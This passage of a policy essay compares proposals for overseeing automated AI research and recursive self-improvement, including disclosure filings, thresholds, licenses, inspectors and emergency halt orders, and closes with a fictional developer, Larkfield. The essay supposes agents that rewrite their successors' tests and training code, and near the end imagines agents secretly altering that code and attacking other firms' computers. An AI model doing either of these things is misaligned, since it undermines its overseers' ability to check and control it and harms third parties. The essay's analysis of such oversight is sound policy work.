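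ARI's figures would therefore be compulsory and mostly secret, while the institute's would be voluntary and mostly public. Publication would let independent researchers check the figures and would leave less for a spy to steal from the government. The institute also wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Under voluntary disclosure, the company with the most worrying figures has the most reason to keep quiet. This is also a problem for pacing, because the government can't apply a threshold for the speed of improvement without knowing the speed. The institute would partly solve this by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and placing its staff inside the companies. These staff could learn things that a quarterly form would not show, but the plan does not specify whether a company could refuse them.

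The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill the institute supports, would make some reporting compulsory. A developer would have to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. The government would learn that the company had such a model, but not how much of the company's research the model was doing.

### Which arrangements need stronger safeguards?

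A threshold based on the amount of automation may miss what the AI systems are allowed to change, which matters most. Suppose two companies each report that agents use 60% of their research compute. At one, the agents run experiments in an isolated system and people decide what goes into the next model. At the other, the agents can rewrite the training code and the tests that the next model must pass. The two filings look the same, but the second arrangement is much closer to recursive self-improvement.

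Jackson leads the Institute for Security and Technology's effort to draw this kind of line. *IST Launches RSI Initiative* reports that the project began with an $875,000 grant, at a time when experts had no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. The project aims to produce actionable risk thresholds, ways to monitor systems and escalate concerns, and guidance for managing the risks, according to the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*.

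A more concrete proposal comes from a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), which sets out five levels:

| What AI does | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Ordinary help with research | No extra restrictions |
| Optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal | Isolated operation and retained logs |
| Proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and compulsory outside tests |
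| Does most of the research process | A special license and continuous audits |
| Completes the whole self-improvement loop | No unsupervised development, and international evaluation of every experiment |

Companies would also have to separate the stages of the loop so that no single system controls all of it, and people would have to approve every major change. This scheme deals with the two companies in the example better than a compute share does. But the levels overlap. An agent that searches for better training settings is optimizing toward a fixed goal, but if it suggests why one setting works, it is also proposing a hypothesis. A regulator would have to decide which rules applied to it, probably many times a week.

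ARI's program could help by making companies report what their agents have permission to change, since examiners can check permission settings.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

According to Huxiu, OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for federal legislation base regulation on models' capabilities and the risk of catastrophe. Huxiu criticizes the plans for not setting separate controls for the different parts of the self-improvement loop. Under that approach, a company could face stricter rules for having a model that can automate research, but might not face them for automating a larger share of its research.

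There is a sensible case for focusing on capabilities, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability before a company puts it to use, and the government need not interfere with thousands of harmless automated experiments. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether its July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, which shows how uncertain such judgments can be, even for reviewers with unusual access. A company could also give a model below the threshold so much unsupervised work that nobody noticed the model's mistakes.

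Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects more broadly that the company plans, like existing laws, do not require a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also accuses each of the three leading developers of abandoning or working around its own safety commitments during the past two years.

The companies' leaders have gone further in public statements. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June, Anthropic called on AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors. By September, Amodei was urging companies to slow frontier development. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI and xAI supported him, but David Sacks, who chairs the president's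 council of science advisers, was dismissive. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also proposed on-site inspectors to test their systems' safety. Inspectors could find out much more than a regulator could from a quarterly form, but the two executives' call for inspectors does not oblige companies to admit them.

### Should governments limit self-improvement now?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, considers inspectors only a first step. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's global policy director, Brakel (2026), called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now and until research has made it safe. He also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China, and not to shield AI companies from liability.

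Concern about AI systems improving themselves predates the proposal. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier "red line" that scientists drew against such self-improvement, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that recognized the risk in their own policies.

Brakel's position makes most sense if AI progress could accelerate out of control within a few months. Filings would then document the process well, but the government would have no time to stop it, whereas a limit would take effect before the damage was done. If the skeptics are right about bottlenecks, a limit would delay useful research for little benefit.

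The main difficulty is deciding what to limit. If recursive self-improvement means a loop with no human involvement, a limit might restrict nothing today, since Anthropic reported that Claude did none of its measured work entirely on its own. If it means any use of AI to build better AI, every leading developer would have to change how it works. Brakel's statement does not define the term or say who would decide that the research had become safe. To impose a limit, a government would need a line like the one the Institute for Security and Technology is trying to draw, and figures like those ARI wants disclosed to see who had crossed it.

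### A committee before a law

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, proposes that Congress create a joint select committee, a temporary panel of members from both chambers that focuses on one subject. The center considers the threat from automated AI research serious and urgent enough to justify one. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that a senator has also proposed a select committee on AI, as Senate Democrats debate how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

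Automated research affects commerce, national security, employment and competition, which separate committees usually handle. A single committee could consider them together and develop some expertise. It could also fail, as did the joint select committee that Congress created in 2011 to reduce the federal deficit. Congress had promised quick votes on whatever that committee recommended, but its members could not agree on anything.

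Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a commission of public officials and private experts, and cites the inquiry into the September 11 attacks as a precedent. That inquiry took about 20 months to deliver its report. In the simple model, with r = 1 and a doubling every six months, software would become about ten times as efficient in that time. Baird allows for the delay by asking for some measures right away, including independent reviewers embedded in AI companies.

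Moran (2026) proposes instead, in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, that Congress rebuild the technology office it had until 1995. Its permanent staff could advise every committee and would not disband after one report. None of these bodies would replace ARI's filings, and all would probably want to read them.

### The case against new federal duties

Critics of ARI's approach object partly to the politics that produces such rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) warns of an alliance between the populist left and right that could pause AI development, block data centers and regulate everything from model safety to competition. It argues that some of these measures may address legitimate concerns, but that together they could constrain American companies and reduce the economic benefits of AI. It recommends that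 the government instead fund more safety research, support CAISI under its new name, and help businesses adopt AI.

ARI's disclosure program is far narrower than that agenda. A company could file every report on time without delaying any experiments. The argument applies better to the rest of the blueprint and to what might happen after the reports are filed. If each large jump in automation prompted a visit from examiners, a cautious company might adopt useful agents more slowly than its competitors in China.

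Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for smaller ones. Suppose compliance takes 20 people at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the reports would cost less than 0.1% of what it spends on computing in a year. But for a company that barely met ARI's $100 million spending threshold, the same $10 million would be a tenth of what it spent on training.

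Unclear definitions are a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised it in comments on a different federal framework. Its example was a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If ARI's regulator took four years to define "autonomous" and "material", almost half of the nine-year program would be over.

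Critics can also argue that it is too early for rules. Salvaggio regards recursive self-improvement as speculative, and a bad measure adopted now could shape how companies organize their research for years. But requiring reports commits the government to much less than imposing limits does, and the regulator could change its measures as it learned more. Waiting would also leave the regulator without early data to compare later reports against. Congress would answer this objection better by making the definitions provisional, with an early review, than by delaying.

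### If AI led most of one company's research

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, files a report for the third quarter of 2028. Autonomous work uses 70% of its research compute, and people examine one output in 5,000. The regulator grades a sample of tasks and concludes that AI leads 60% of Larkfield's research. No incident has occurred, and Larkfield has reported everything truthfully.

| Plan | What would happen next | What would remain open |
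|---|---|---|
| ARI's disclosure program alone | The regulator could examine Larkfield and ask for more detailed reports | Larkfield could continue as before |
| ARI's whole blueprint | Larkfield would have to follow the thresholds and stopping conditions in its safety framework | How strict those conditions would be |
| Institute for Progress | Officials would compare the case with CAISI's thresholds and consider ways to shift resources | Whether Larkfield would have disclosed the figures at all |
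| Huxiu's five levels | Larkfield would need a special license and continuous audits | Who would grant the license |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans | The result would depend on what Larkfield's models could do and how dangerous that was | Whether the 70% would matter |
| Future of Life Institute | Governments would press Larkfield to cut back until research made the practice safe | Which work would have to stop |
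| Center for American Progress | A joint committee could hold hearings and propose a law | What Larkfield would do in the meantime |
| Center for Data Innovation | The government would fund safety research and CAISI | Whether anyone would check Larkfield |

The Institute for Security and Technology is not in the table because it is still working out when monitoring should intensify. Larkfield would be a good test of its thresholds.

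Under the disclosure program alone, the regulator could not make Larkfield hire more reviewers, take permissions away from its agents or pause its research.

The rest of ARI's blueprint would add those powers. Larkfield's safety framework would have to state when the company would stop developing or using a model, and government examiners would check that it kept to those conditions. In ARI's example, if people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, development or use should halt until they resolve the dispute. If Larkfield claimed that its monitoring software made up for the low rate of human review and examiners disagreed, the company could have to stop further work on the model. ARI sets no time limit for resolving such disputes.

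ARI would allow an emergency order for dangers not foreseen in the standards. Only senior officials in offices named by law could issue one, with advice from technical experts. They could halt development, internal use or public release, require specific safeguards, or recall a model already in service. The order would take effect at once.

The halt could last much longer than the 72 hours ARI would allow without a court petition. If officials issued an order at noon on a Friday and petitioned the court by noon on Monday, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case. It would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period, but ARI doesn't say how long that period should be. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent, and Larkfield could appeal.

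Critics who fear misuse of federal power would probably object to this authority more than to any filing. ARI can reply that the administration already blocks model releases without publishing any criteria, and that named officials, a legal test and a judge would be an improvement.

The 70% figure would probably not meet that test, since a company can automate most of its research without putting anyone in immediate danger. The government would have a much stronger case if examiners found that Larkfield's agents had secretly changed the code that trains their successor and that the resulting model was attacking other companies' computers. Examiners would have to report such a danger immediately if neither the federal standards nor Larkfield's framework covered it. They might find it by following up on the filing, but a report of compute shares and review rates would not show it.
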